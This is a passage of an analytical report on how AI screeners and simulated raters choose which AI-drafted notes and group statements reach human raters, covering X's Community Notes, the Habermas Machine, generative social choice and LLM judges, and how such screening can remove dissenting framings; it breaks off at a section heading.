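Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent has preferences about the outcome, while a screener may only predict ratings. This difference matters because, as Rosenthal points out in *The Setter Model* (2012), nobody can predict the outcome of a controlled agenda without knowing the setter's preferences.

A filter that discards 75 of every 100 drafts at random limits what people can approve, but it doesn't favour any kind of draft, so over many posts each kind loses about the same share. A filter that predicts approval favours some kinds, usually those that resemble past successes. Its errors, including any tendency to predict one side's ratings better than the other's, determine which kinds it favours.

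The analogy is weaker on whose interests the selection serves. In the budget model, the superintendent wants more spending than the voters do and can exploit them more easily by knowing their preferences precisely. A screener on Community Notes is meant to find drafts that raters will like, so better predictions help the raters. If it predicted their ratings perfectly and always passed the best-liked draft, they would lose nothing by their own standard.

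That favourable case assumes that operators want to submit every note raters would approve. On X, the quota gives them a reason to drop a draft that has only a fair chance of approval, even if it would have added a different explanation.

### When raters can write their own

Romer and Rosenthal attributed the official's power to "barriers to entry" in formulating alternatives. Community Notes has lower barriers, since any volunteer who dislikes the AI drafts can write a note. If volunteers did this quickly and often, screeners would control only which AI drafts enter the pool.

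But writing a note takes time. Lupia (1992) modelled a similar problem in ballot initiatives, which let citizens put their own proposals to a vote but are costly to get on the ballot. He identified conditions under which initiatives help the majority get its way, and others under which they serve well-organised minorities that gain control of the agenda.

Volunteers who write a competing note have to research the claim and find sources while the post keeps spreading. If they see an acceptable AI note, they may decide that a better one isn't worth the effort. They also don't know what the screener has blocked, so someone who would have recognised the closed-bridge explanation as the best one in a few seconds has to discover the closure independently. The right to write a note therefore protects raters best on popular posts about familiar subjects, where someone is likely to know the missing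 fact.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which drafts group consensus statements, is the best-documented system in which simulated raters choose what real people may vote on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a short opinion. A language model drafts group statements from these opinions, and a second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The system uses the Schulze voting rule, which compares statements in pairs, to combine the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. The rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

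The participants rank several of these winners, and the Schulze rule picks one. They write criticisms of the chosen statement, the system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, and they rank again. Finally, they choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

Tessler and colleagues' main article says only that the model samples many statements, but *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* gives the counts. The system drafts 16 statements and keeps one, and does this four times, so participants rank four of its 64 drafts. If the revision stage uses the same numbers, people see eight of 128 drafts for each question.

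Some selection is unavoidable because raters don't have time to read every candidate. In one experiment, the machine's statements averaged about 126 words, so reading 64 of them (about 8,000 words) would take more than half an hour. The whole discussion of a question took about 15 minutes.

Picking the best of 16 drafts four times can also make the finalists very similar. Suppose a quarter of the drafts are cautious compromises, and the simulated raters always prefer them to anything else. A batch of 16 contains at least one 99% of the time, so all four finalists are cautious compromises 96% of the time, compared with 0.4% if the system picked four drafts at random. The simulated raters' real preferences are surely less uniform, but repeated selection by one predictor can turn a common type of draft into the only type that people see. A framing that made up half the drafts but always came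 second would almost never reach people.

### What people compared

The main comparison with human mediators involved 75 groups of six, with one member of each group randomly chosen as mediator. The researchers trained the mediators to write group statements and promised a bonus for statements their group preferred, but none was a professional mediator. In each round, participants compared one statement from the machine with one from the mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

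The 56% result is for the statement the machine chose. Participants didn't rank the drafts that the simulated raters had discarded, so 56% is the whole system's success rate against amateur mediators.

Several other experiments covered the process around the statements:

- Participants preferred revised statements to initial ones 64% to 68% of the time in three sets of groups. In a further experiment, statements from a version of the machine that had read the criticisms beat those from a version that hadn't.
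- Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. It didn't change when people only read and rated each other's opinions.
- The same pattern appeared in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region.

Tessler and colleagues also removed the reward model to test how much it contributes. This test is informative because it shows people unselected drafts. *habermas machine*, a LessWrong post summarising the research, reproduces one session on compulsory voting in which participants ranked statements made in four ways. The full system won the first vote and a version without the simulated election won the second, but one session isn't enough to tell which is better on average.

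The same session contains evidence for both sides of the argument about variety. AI drafting added an option, since the statement that won the first vote proposed a compromise no participant had suggested, that governments encourage turnout without coercion. But after the criticisms, the four new statements all closely resembled that winner.

Minority opinions had more influence than a simple majority vote would suggest. The researchers estimated how much each side's opinions had influenced a statement by comparing the texts numerically. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. These are averages across many groups, so any particular minority may have had no say.

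### Objections to the goal

Other critics dispute the aim of the selection. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus can conflict with the free exchange of reasons that Habermas had in mind. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the norms and values that DeepMind built into the machine.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that useful common ground can include a clear statement of where a group agrees and where it disagrees. A reward model trained on preferences may rank such a statement below a smoother one, in which case the group never gets to consider it. Tessler and colleagues reply that their statements can reflect a range of opinions, and that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a debate without agreeing with all of it. Finding out whether the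 simulated raters let enough of those statements through would require examining the discarded drafts.

### How many drafts are enough

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* also criticises the Schulze voting rule, which can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. The rule's protection against near-duplicates can make this worse. Suppose a pool holds 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins, because the rule treats the 99 neutral statements as one.

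The researchers propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In the insult example, any group with more than 1% of the voters could block the insult, because its members prefer 99% of the pool to it.

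The veto depends on which alternatives are in the pool. Suppose a 30% minority prefers eight of ten statements to the majority's favourite. That is 80% of the pool, so the minority can block the favourite. If a screener deletes five of those eight, the minority prefers only three of the remaining five, or 60%, and loses its veto. This happens even though no voter has changed their mind and the voting rule still protects minorities in proportion to their size.

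To compare statements, the researchers calculate how far each one falls short of the standard. This shortfall, called the critical epsilon, is zero if no group can block the statement and grows as blocking it becomes easier. They tested this with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements per topic, but gave each selection method only 20 voters and 20 statements chosen at random. The table gives the average shortfall on abortion, measured against the full set. The figures for conservatives come from a separate, all-conservative set of simulated voters.

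| Method | General population | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule designed for proportional veto | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Statement written by a GPT model that knew only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Statement written by a GPT model that knew the sampled voters' personas | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

A good voting rule could find something close to common ground in a pool of 20 random statements, so shrinking the pool did little damage by itself. The choice of voting rule mattered more. The Schulze rule, which also chose from only 20 statements, had a shortfall of 0.0108 with the general population.

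An AI that didn't know the population it was writing for did much worse. When all the voters were conservative, the statement from a model that knew only the topic was worse than one picked at random. Describing the voters to the model helped a lot, but it still did worse than the proportional veto rule. The voters were personas run on GPT-5 mini, so the experiment needs repeating with people, but it separates the effect of a small pool from the effect of a skewed one.

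No fixed number of drafts is always enough. The researchers proved that the number a method must sample to come reliably within a given shortfall grows with the inverse square of that shortfall, so halving the tolerated shortfall requires about four times as many drafts. This number doesn't depend on population size. They also proved that producing a good statement takes far fewer drafts than identifying which statement is good, so a generator may write an excellent compromise before the selection method has enough information to identify it.

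### Generative social choice

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) choose a small set of statements, called a slate, that represents the range of opinion, rather than look for one statement that everyone can accept. A minority view can then have its own statement.

The method uses a language model to predict how well a given statement would represent a given person, which makes the model a simulated rater, and to write new statements that suit a given group as well as possible. An algorithm uses these outputs to build the slate one statement at a time.

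The researchers proved that the slate meets a standard they call balanced justified representation. Suppose 100 people share a slate of five statements, so that each statement represents 20 people. If at least 20 people would all rate the same possible statement "excellent" or better, the standard guarantees that at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate "excellent" or better.

The guarantee covers all possible statements, including those nobody has written, but only if the language model performs both tasks perfectly. Suppose 20 residents would all strongly endorse a statement that accepts the bus lanes but opens them to ambulances. If the model never writes that statement, the slate can leave all 20 with one they find merely acceptable. Checking the slate against only the statements the model did write would not reveal this problem.

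Fish and colleagues used the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion policy to produce five statements, then showed these to a new sample of 100. After the researchers matched people to statements in equal-sized groups, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. This result doesn't show that the slate was the best possible one, since another statement might have served some group better.

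Later work addresses this weakness by widening the pool. In their sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia describe PROSE, a system that uses GPT-4o. They acknowledge that the model gives no guarantees about its answers, so PROSE considers many candidate statements from several kinds of prompt. Adding statements doesn't affect their theoretical results. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) reports that Fish and colleagues had already used a similar remedy. They generated statements from clusters or random samples of opinions because their model didn't respond well enough to the requested group size.

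PROSE and the Habermas Machine both write more statements than they use. PROSE does this to guard against a flawed generator. In the Habermas Machine, the extra drafts also give the reward model more influence on which statements are chosen. Extra drafts help most when they come from different prompts or opinions, and least when one predictor selects among many versions of the same idea.

### Bland notes

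Bridging itself also pushes notes towards sameness. Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI-written notes might converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, because that is a safe way to get approval from both sides. They feared this would also devalue more expressive or nuanced human notes.

If a developer trains an AI writer only to maximise a predicted bridging score, the writer will keep producing one kind of note that scores well. A note with an unusual explanation might do better with real volunteers, but the predictor was trained on few notes like it and is unlikely to score it highly. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that are written in a new style, or that frame or research the post differently.

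AI could also widen the pool. A human volunteer typically writes from one perspective, whereas a language model could produce drafts from several. Whether this happens depends on the prompts and on the screener that chooses among the drafts.

In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) asked nine language models for ranked lists of answers and compared the ideas in them. The prompts were general, such as requests for advice, titles and metaphors, and did not involve notes. On 93 of 100 prompts, the models' lists overlapped more than chance would predict. Wigler and Tsfasman warn of "false plurality", in which a user consults several AI systems and mistakes their shared default answer for independent agreement.

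The overlap depended heavily on the question, averaging 6.5 times the chance level on the 24 narrowest prompts but only 1.09 times on the 13 broadest. Repeated questioning also brought out rarer ideas that a single answer would have left out.

This suggests that AI note writers will agree most on questions with one right answer, such as the official ambulance response time, where agreement is useful. They may differ more on the broader question of which fact to put in the note. A system that asks for one answer and keeps the most predictable version will lose much of that variety.

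Different models also provided more variety than different personas. A classifier picked the correct model out of the nine 88% of the time, based on the ideas in an answer. When Wigler and Tsfasman gave a single model five personas, a classifier identified the persona 32% of the time, against 20% by chance. An operator who wants varied drafts would probably do better with unrelated models than with one model given several personas. The Community Writer chooses between drafts from two closely related versions of Grok.

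### Choosing a varied set

Li and colleagues propose a screening step that saves raters' time without filling the pool with duplicates. Software would group notes that mean nearly the same thing, then show raters a small, varied selection.

Suppose an AI writer has twelve drafts for the bus-lane post, and predicts each one's chance of Helpful status as follows.

| Framing | Drafts | Chance of each |
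|---|---|---|
| Official figures only | 8 | 20% |
| Closed bridge caused the delays | 2 | 12% |
| Chart shows another city | 1 | 10% |
| Flat denial | 1 | 8% |

If a screener passes the four highest-scoring drafts, raters see four versions of a note citing the official figures, and the post gets a note about 20% of the time. Passing the best draft from each group instead gives them four different notes. If the notes' chances of approval are independent, at least one is approved 42% of the time, for the same number of ratings.

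However, the varied set has a lower average chance of approval, at 12.5% compared with 20% for the near-duplicates. Under X's hit-rate rule, an operator who submitted the varied set would get a smaller quota, despite doubling the chance that this post gets a note. This penalty would disappear if X counted only the best result on each post, but operators might then submit too many notes.

Grouping by meaning can also go wrong when software compares overall similarity. It may put together two notes that share most of their words and sources but disagree about whether the lanes caused the delays. An operator can check for this by having people read a sample of the groups and look for notes that contradict each other.

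For group statements, removing duplicates can weaken minorities under a proportional veto rule. In the pool of 99 neutral statements and one insulting one, the duplicates allow a small minority to block the insulting one. If software reduces the 99 to a single representative, the pool contains two statements, and only a group of more than half the voters can block the insulting one. A system could avoid this by showing people one statement from each set of duplicates while giving it the weight of all the drafts it represents.

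## Which dissenting framings screening removes

A dissenting framing describes or answers a post differently from most of the pool. The view that no note is needed can also be one. Eight of the twelve bus-lane drafts gave only the official figures, so the drafts about the closed bridge were dissenting. If eight drafts had mentioned the bridge, a draft with only the official figures would have been dissenting instead. A framing can therefore be rare among the drafts and still appeal to raters on both sides.

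### Four test cases

A draft that gives the official figures and calls the poster a liar isn't a dissenting framing, because most of the pool shares its account of the post and a calmer version would give readers the same information. It becomes one if the sharp wording adds a separate claim, for example that the poster knew the chart came from another city.

A draft might cite a motorists' association, which only opponents of the bus lanes trust. If the association repeats the official figures, the writer can link to the official source instead and keep the explanation. But if only the association measured how long ambulances waited near the closed bridge, a rule against its website would remove the explanation along with the source.

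Framings that rest on local facts are the clearest case of what screening removes. For example, residents may know that a bridge closed in March, but the only evidence is a notice at the site and some messages in a neighbourhood chat group. An AI writer will find the official response times but nothing about the bridge. A resident's note that attributes the delays to the closure gives a different cause from the AI's note, so it dissents whatever its tone.

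The view that no note is needed conflicts with almost every draft, because the other drafts assume that the post needs correcting. People who hold this view often write nothing, so a count of drafts would miss them. They can also express it in a note on X, which lets both volunteers and AI writers label a post as either potentially misleading or not misleading.

Volunteers often disagree about that label. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, studied about 1.8 million notes and found that 69% of posts with more than one note had notes with conflicting labels. Since early 2023, about 68% of posts with notes have had at least one person object, in a rating or a note, that no note is needed. This objection is common, but it may have little support on any given post.

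### Would raters have rejected these drafts anyway?

Bridging should reject one-sided notes. If only supporters of the bus lanes like a draft, its intercept stays low and the public never sees it. A screener that blocks the draft before anyone rates it saves about ten ratings and doesn't change what the public sees.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that notes that lost Helpful status were more polarised than notes that kept it. It also found that the scores of the notes that lost it rose most when the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings of people with dissimilar viewpoints. Screening for neutral wording seems compatible with broad appeal. Li and Bakker, who used ClaimOpinion to check their drafts, found that left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave AI notes a higher share of Helpful ratings than human notes.

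But the objection applies only to one-sided drafts. In the toy example, Ana and Dee were on opposite sides, but both rated the closed-bridge note Helpful. How much harm screening does depends on which of the four cases a draft belongs to.

Raters would probably have rejected a draft that calls a post's author a liar. Meta lists neutral or unbiased language among the reasons raters can give for their verdict, and *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a dataset paper on why people find notes helpful, includes opinion, bias and argumentative wording among the reasons for finding a note unhelpful. Blocking such a draft rarely removes its content, because the pool usually has a calmer draft that gives the same account. However, raters might have accepted an accusation that was true and well documented.

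Raters seem to mind a partisan source much less. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) estimates that left-leaning sources lower a note's perceived helpfulness by 3.80% and right-leaning ones by 1.54%. A screener that rejected every note with a partisan source would block many that people would have approved. None of the rejectors that Miller and colleagues describe checks a source's politics, but a model that learns from past verdicts could still penalize partisan links too heavily. The estimates are averages over many subjects, and the penalty may be larger on the most divisive ones.

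The objection fails for the local fact about the bridge. Both sides might welcome the news, but the AI system has no way to confirm it. The Community Writer would not write a note without a source, and a rejector that searched the web for support would find none. This caution is sensible, since an AI writer that published unsupported rumours would be worse, but it tends to screen out notes on subjects where people near the event know things that aren't on the web. Miller and colleagues observe that human notes often do well on topics that change quickly or require nuanced awareness.

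### The view that no note is needed

X's rules exclude notes that defend a post, however raters score them. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, audited the scoring code and found that only notes calling a post misleading can reach Helpful status. Supernotes also uses only notes that call a post misleading. X has said it plans to lift its restriction as it continues to evaluate the quality of its rankings.

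Wack and Warren collected posts that X users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes defending 1,557 of these posts, and X published none of the notes. Raters marked the defending notes Helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called the posts misleading. That advantage is specific to the sampled posts, but even across all notes since 2023, defending notes did only a few points worse than critical ones.

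X also shows defending notes to other raters as additional information, so a volunteer who reads that the bus-lane post is only an opinion may look more critically at the notes that try to correct it. A screener that predicts Helpful status would block every defending note, since none can reach that status, and raters would not see the argument it makes. X's quota also discourages these notes, because one that collects enough ratings can lower a writer's hit rate but never raise it. When the Community Writer skips a post it classifies as accurate, raters see no explanation.

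Volunteers can still express this view by rating critical notes Not Helpful, and they seem to do so. Wack and Warren found that, among posts with at least one critical note, X had published one on 15.5% of those that Grok judged true and 27.5% of those it judged false. Grok makes mistakes, but a second AI system agreed with about 84% of its "true" verdicts in a sample. Some of the published notes on accurate posts were useful, since 37.4% added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

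X's rule is therefore the main reason readers never see a note confirming that a post is accurate. Screening also keeps raters from seeing the argument, but this is a smaller loss.

### An error about one side

If a screener underestimates one side's ratings, it can block a draft that would appeal to both sides. As in the toy example, a note's intercept is roughly the average of the two sides' ratings minus the global mean of 0.5. This table compares a screener's predictions with the ratings people would actually give, ignoring the small penalty on intercepts.

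| Draft | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Note intercept | Result at a threshold of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed bridge, predicted | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.38 | Blocked |
| Closed bridge, real | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.45 | Would reach Helpful status |
| Official figures, predicted | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.42 | Passed |
| Official figures, real | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.42 | Reaches Helpful status |

The screener predicts the left-leaning raters' ratings perfectly and underestimates the right-leaning raters' ratings by 0.14. This lowers the predicted intercept by 0.07, half the size of the error, which is enough to block the draft. Volunteers approve the official figures, and nobody finds out that both sides preferred the explanation about the bridge. A screener with no threshold that kept the higher-scoring draft would make the same choice.

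In this example, a note that every rater calls Helpful has an intercept of 0.5, only 0.10 above the threshold. If the screener underestimates either side by more than 0.20, it will block the note.

Overall accuracy can hide such an error. If right-leaning raters gave 30% of the ratings in a test set and the predictions for everyone else were perfect, the average error on the closed-bridge note would be only 0.04.

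Overestimating a note does less harm to the final choice than underestimating it, because people still rate the note and can reject it. They lose time, though, and the wasted ratings might have helped another note.

### Flattened groups and exaggerated ones

Researchers have mostly tested simulated raters on opinion surveys, giving a language model a description of a person and comparing its answers with real people's. Two kinds of error recur in these tests, and they affect selection differently.

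Simulated members of a group agree with one another too much. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared models' answers with a survey of US voters. On abortion, 40% of the real subgroups were nearly unanimous, meaning more than 95% of members gave the same answer, compared with 80% of the simulated subgroups. Training on survey data doesn't reliably fix this. The best fine-tuned model in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reproduced only half of the spread in people's answers.

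When a simulation flattens a group, its simulated raters tend to give the group's majority answer. If 70% of right-leaning raters would approve a note, the simulated raters may approve it almost unanimously, and the screener will pass a note that human raters then leave unpublished. If only 40% would approve, simulated approval falls to nearly zero and the screener rejects the note, but it would probably have failed with human raters anyway. For Community Notes, flattening alone therefore wastes human ratings more than it blocks good notes.

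AI pre-screening does more damage in systems that choose a slate of statements to represent different opinions. Suppose a fifth of the people on each side of a bus-lane dispute care mainly about access for disabled passengers. That could be enough support to get their statement on the slate, but if the simulated members of each side all repeat their side's majority view, the statement will appear to have no supporters.

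In the second kind of error, the model exaggerates how far politics determines a person's answer. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation among simulated respondents. This error can block bridging notes. Because the closed-bridge note clears the lanes of blame, a model may associate it with supporters of the lanes and predict that opponents will reject it, even though many real opponents may accept that the bridge was closed.

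The size of the error can also differ between groups. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the best simulator's scores correlated with people's real scores at 0.37 overall, but at 0.17 among conservatives and 0.22 among liberals. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence of a difference between the two sides. Some drop within each group is expected, because politics no longer helps the simulator tell people apart.

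In a test with preregistered predictions, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that simulated respondents ranked questions by average answer fairly accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.71, and anticipated group differences on three of four dimensions. Some of the misses were in the wrong direction. For example, the simulation predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for a shorter time than White respondents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. One possible reason is access to air conditioning, the kind of everyday circumstance that a persona leaves out.

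These results apply most directly to screeners built on personas. A panel that learns from each rater's past ratings has much more information about how members of a group differ. Changing the prompt can also help. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they simulate its members one by one. An operator might therefore get better predictions by asking what share of right-leaning raters would approve a note than by asking a single simulated Republican whether they would approve it.

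### Collaborative Notes

Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, lets volunteers restore what an AI system has left out. When a volunteer with a strong writing record flags a post, Grok reads the post, its comments, any pictures or video and the existing notes, and drafts a note. The draft must pass the quality gates for language, spam, style and estimated accuracy, with up to ten retries. Volunteers rate a draft that passes and can suggest changes, and Grok may write a new version in response.

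The gates for style and accuracy could remove dissenting framings, and retries can make the loss hard to notice. Suppose 40% of Grok's drafts about the bus lanes mention the closed bridge and 60% give only the official figures. The accuracy gate can't confirm the closure, so it passes 20% of the bridge drafts and 90% of the others. On the first attempt, 8% of posts get a note about the bridge, 54% get one with only the official figures, and 38% get no note. If each retry produces a fresh draft, almost every post ends up with a note. The retries raise the share of posts with a note about the bridge from 8% to 13%, still far below the 40% of drafts that mention it.

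De and colleagues studied every collaborative note written up to 5 May 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Two of the researchers read a sample of the suggestions to develop a classification scheme, which GPT-5.5 then applied to the rest. GPT-5.5 agreed well with both researchers on a fresh sample of 100. Apart from a few unintelligible comments, the suggestions fell into seven classes.

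| What the suggestion does | Share of suggestions | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes a claim in the note | 40.1% | The full clip contradicts the note |
| Comments on policy, including whether a note is needed | 21.4% | Note not needed |
| Adds or requests context | 15.7% | Explain how net worth differs from cash |
| Criticises a source | 7.3% | Wikipedia isn't reliable enough |
| Makes a value judgment | 6.7% | Accuses the note of defending a paedophile |
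| Objects to the use of AI | 4.8% | Leave notes to the community |
| Edits wording or format | 4.1% | Put the sources on a new line |

The researchers had Grok compare each version of a note with the next and count a suggestion as at least partly adopted only if the text had changed in the way the person proposed. By this measure, the system adopted 37.7% of source critiques and 31.3% of edits to wording or format, but only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of value judgments. Factual challenges and added context were also among the suggestions most likely to be adopted, while the system rarely adopted subjective comments on policy.

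Three of the four test cases therefore have a fair chance of repair, because a volunteer can get Grok to soften harsh wording, replace a distrusted source, or add the closed bridge. The view that no note is needed does badly, though the measure overstates how badly, because a new version of a note can't adopt the suggestion that the note shouldn't exist. Nor can it adopt many objections to AI, such as a demand that X delete the note.

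The people who make the repairs, the raters of collaborative notes, have more polarised rater factors than people who rate ordinary notes. They have also cast far more ratings, 936 on average compared with 252, and about 83% have earned the right to write notes. A resident who knows about the bridge but seldom uses Community Notes is unlikely to be among them.

### Why the system ignores value judgments

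The benign explanation for the 1.2% is that value judgments don't belong in a note. Community Notes exists to add factual context, and many of these comments are insults or off topic. A note that adopted them would probably lose support on one side. De and colleagues found that a note's score tended to improve less when it adopted suggestions from people with extreme rater factors.

More worryingly, the class may also contain legitimate dissent. The instructions to GPT-5.5 put personal opinions and moral or political judgments in the same class as insults and off-topic remarks. Suppose a volunteer writes that the bus-lane note is accurate but treats ambulance times as the only thing that matters and ignores passengers who depend on the buses. That is an argument about which facts are relevant, and raters on both sides might find it fair, but GPT-5.5 could easily classify it as a value judgment.

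The data can't show what adopting more of these comments would do. De and colleagues used 285 revisions to measure how a note's score changed after the system adopted each class of suggestion, and left out classes with fewer than 20 cases. The system adopted 1.2% of the 696 value judgments, or about eight, so that class would have been left out. The selective labels problem also applies here, since raters can't judge revisions that Grok never made.

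The system rarely adopted policy comments, but when it did, the note's intercept rose by about 0.086 more than it otherwise would have, about the same as for factual challenges (0.085) and edits to wording or format (0.081). This doesn't prove that the system should have adopted more policy comments, because the ones it adopted may have been the most sensible. The category also mixes claims that no note is needed with practical remarks, such as which language a note should use.

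Judging from the published examples, the innocent explanation probably accounts for most of the 1.2%. That leaves open how many of the other comments were arguments about relevance, which people could find out by reading a sample of the ignored suggestions.

### Why so few collaborative notes succeed

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, a far lower share than for notes written by AI or people alone. De and colleagues point to a shortage of ratings rather than to the gates or Grok's choice of suggestions. The median collaborative note had five raters, half the number a note effectively needs for Helpful status, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones.

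Revision makes the shortage worse because each new version starts with no ratings. Of the people who rated a first version, 40.9% came back for the second and 21.7% for the fifth. The researchers suggest that some volunteers dislike working on AI notes, or feel they have to write a suggestion as well as give a rating.

Human feedback improved the notes. Final versions scored higher than first drafts on average, and notes that went through more versions gained more. Collaborative notes still had the lowest average intercepts of the three kinds, partly because a shortage of ratings lowers a note's intercept.

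The posts also differ. On 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note, nobody had proposed another kind, perhaps because those posts were harder to check or had smaller audiences. The 1.8% is therefore poor evidence that Grok left out framings people wanted. It better supports the main argument for screening, that raters' attention is scarce, and suggests that a system that sends volunteers several versions of a note needs to carry ratings over from one version to the next.

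### Choosing an AI judge by agreement with the average

Operators usually choose a screener by testing several models against past human verdicts and keeping the one that agrees best. This can remove a minority view before the screener reads any drafts. The clearest demonstration is *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), in which three qualified examiners and 26 AI models graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. For each essay, all the graders had the same question, official grading rules and model answer.

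The examiners and the models broadly agreed on ten of the answers. The sharpest disagreement was over three essays that reached the right conclusion without citing the legal provision that decided the case. The grading rules don't cover that situation. Examiner A treated the omission as a failure of reasoning, while B and C gave credit for the rest of the argument.

| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average |
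|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

No AI model consistently graded these essays as A did. Of the 26 models, 22 gave average scores in or near the range of B and C, and three averaged between that range and A's scores. The remaining model, GPT-5.4 Nano, came closest to A with an average of 2.33, but it gave one essay 5.5.

Choosing the model that best matched the panel's average would have discarded A's reading even if some model had reproduced it. On these essays, a model that graded exactly like A would miss the average by 3.7 points, and one that graded like B would miss it by 1.6. A model that gave all three essays a 5 would miss it by less than 0.2, although no examiner gave any of them a 5.

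More capable models didn't solve the problem. Eight of the models had also sat the exam, with their answers mixed in among those of 42 students. The best scored 20 out of 30, and none of the eight graded like A. Agreement among the models didn't prevent the problem either. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, three leading models agreed with one another at 0.77 and the examiners at 0.36, largely because the models shared the majority's reading of the disputed essays.

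Choosing the model that best predicts the average rating is the equivalent mistake for a bridging screener. If most past ratings of bus-lane notes came from supporters of the lanes, a model that predicted only supporters' ratings well could score higher than one that was reasonably accurate about both sides. The scoring algorithm corrects for that imbalance when it rates a note, but a simple accuracy test doesn't.

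The exam evidence comes from three essays and one dissenting examiner, so it can't show how common A's reading is among examiners or how often AI judges miss a minority view elsewhere. Grading an essay against a model answer is also a narrower task than predicting what a divided public will find helpful.

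## What human approval of screened items shows about the screener

An operator who puts a screener to work soon has evidence that seems to confirm the choice, because volunteers rate the notes it lets through and approve some of them. Miller and colleagues write that volunteers' ratings "demonstrate the utility of AI generated notes". That is a claim about the notes, and the ratings support it. Extending it to the filters takes a longer argument:

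1. People decide every publication.
2. Their verdict is independent of the screener.
3. They approve most of what the screener lets through.
4. Therefore the screener is sound.

Each premise is partly true, but the conclusion wouldn't follow even if all of them were completely true. The premises concern drafts that people saw, and a screener's main job is to decide which drafts to withhold.

### A veto over what passes

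People decide whether each note is published on X, as Li and colleagues proposed. If the rejectors pass a false or insulting note about the bus lanes, volunteers can still keep it off the post, however bad the screener is.

Volunteers don't always decide whether a post goes without a note. In roughly 158,000 cases, the Community Writer had a draft but software decided not to submit it. Similarly, a manager who interviews everyone on a shortlist decides every hire, but can't hire an applicant whom the recruiter left off. Unlike the manager, volunteers can write a note themselves, but they would first have to find out about the closed bridge.

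The Deletion Model also ends some votes early, after as few as three ratings.

### How independent the verdict is

Volunteers don't seem to approve AI notes automatically. About nine in ten posts on which the Community Writer submits a note end up without a Helpful one. Li and Bakker also compared 21,978 pairs of ratings from 10,345 volunteers who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The volunteers gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of pairs, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%. X labels AI notes on the rating form, which may have raised or lowered their ratings, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the quality of the notes.

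Even a freely cast vote can depend statistically on the screener. X trained the Helpfulness Rejector on Community Notes data to predict volunteers' verdicts, so if it works as intended, its decisions will match theirs. When volunteers then approve a note, their approval confirms the rejector's prediction but doesn't independently check the standard it learned.

A high approval rate can be misleading if raters share a weakness. For example, many volunteers might trust any note that links to a major newspaper, even if the article doesn't address the claim. A screener trained on their past verdicts would pass such notes, the volunteers would approve them, and the approval rate would be high. A fact-checker who read the articles could notice the problem, but more ratings from the same volunteers would not expose it.

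### An approval rate needs a baseline

When undecided notes are counted, human raters don't approve most of the notes that X's largest AI writer submits. R Street's approval rate for AI notes in general is higher, at 88.8%, but only because it leaves out undecided notes.

Judging a screener by its approval rate requires comparing that rate with the share of all drafts that volunteers would approve. If volunteers approve 40% of the drafts that pass the screener but would approve only 10% of all drafts, the screener is doing very well. If they would approve 40% of all drafts, it is doing no better than random selection. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of how people would have rated the drafts the screener blocked.

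Comparing AI writers with one another doesn't provide this baseline. Miller and colleagues found that, among notes with enough ratings to judge, the Community Writer had a higher rate of Helpful notes than the other AI writers combined (p = 0.037). But the other writers submit most of their notes on posts from the smaller feeds, and operators such as Li and Bakker also screen their drafts.

### Two screeners with the same approval rate

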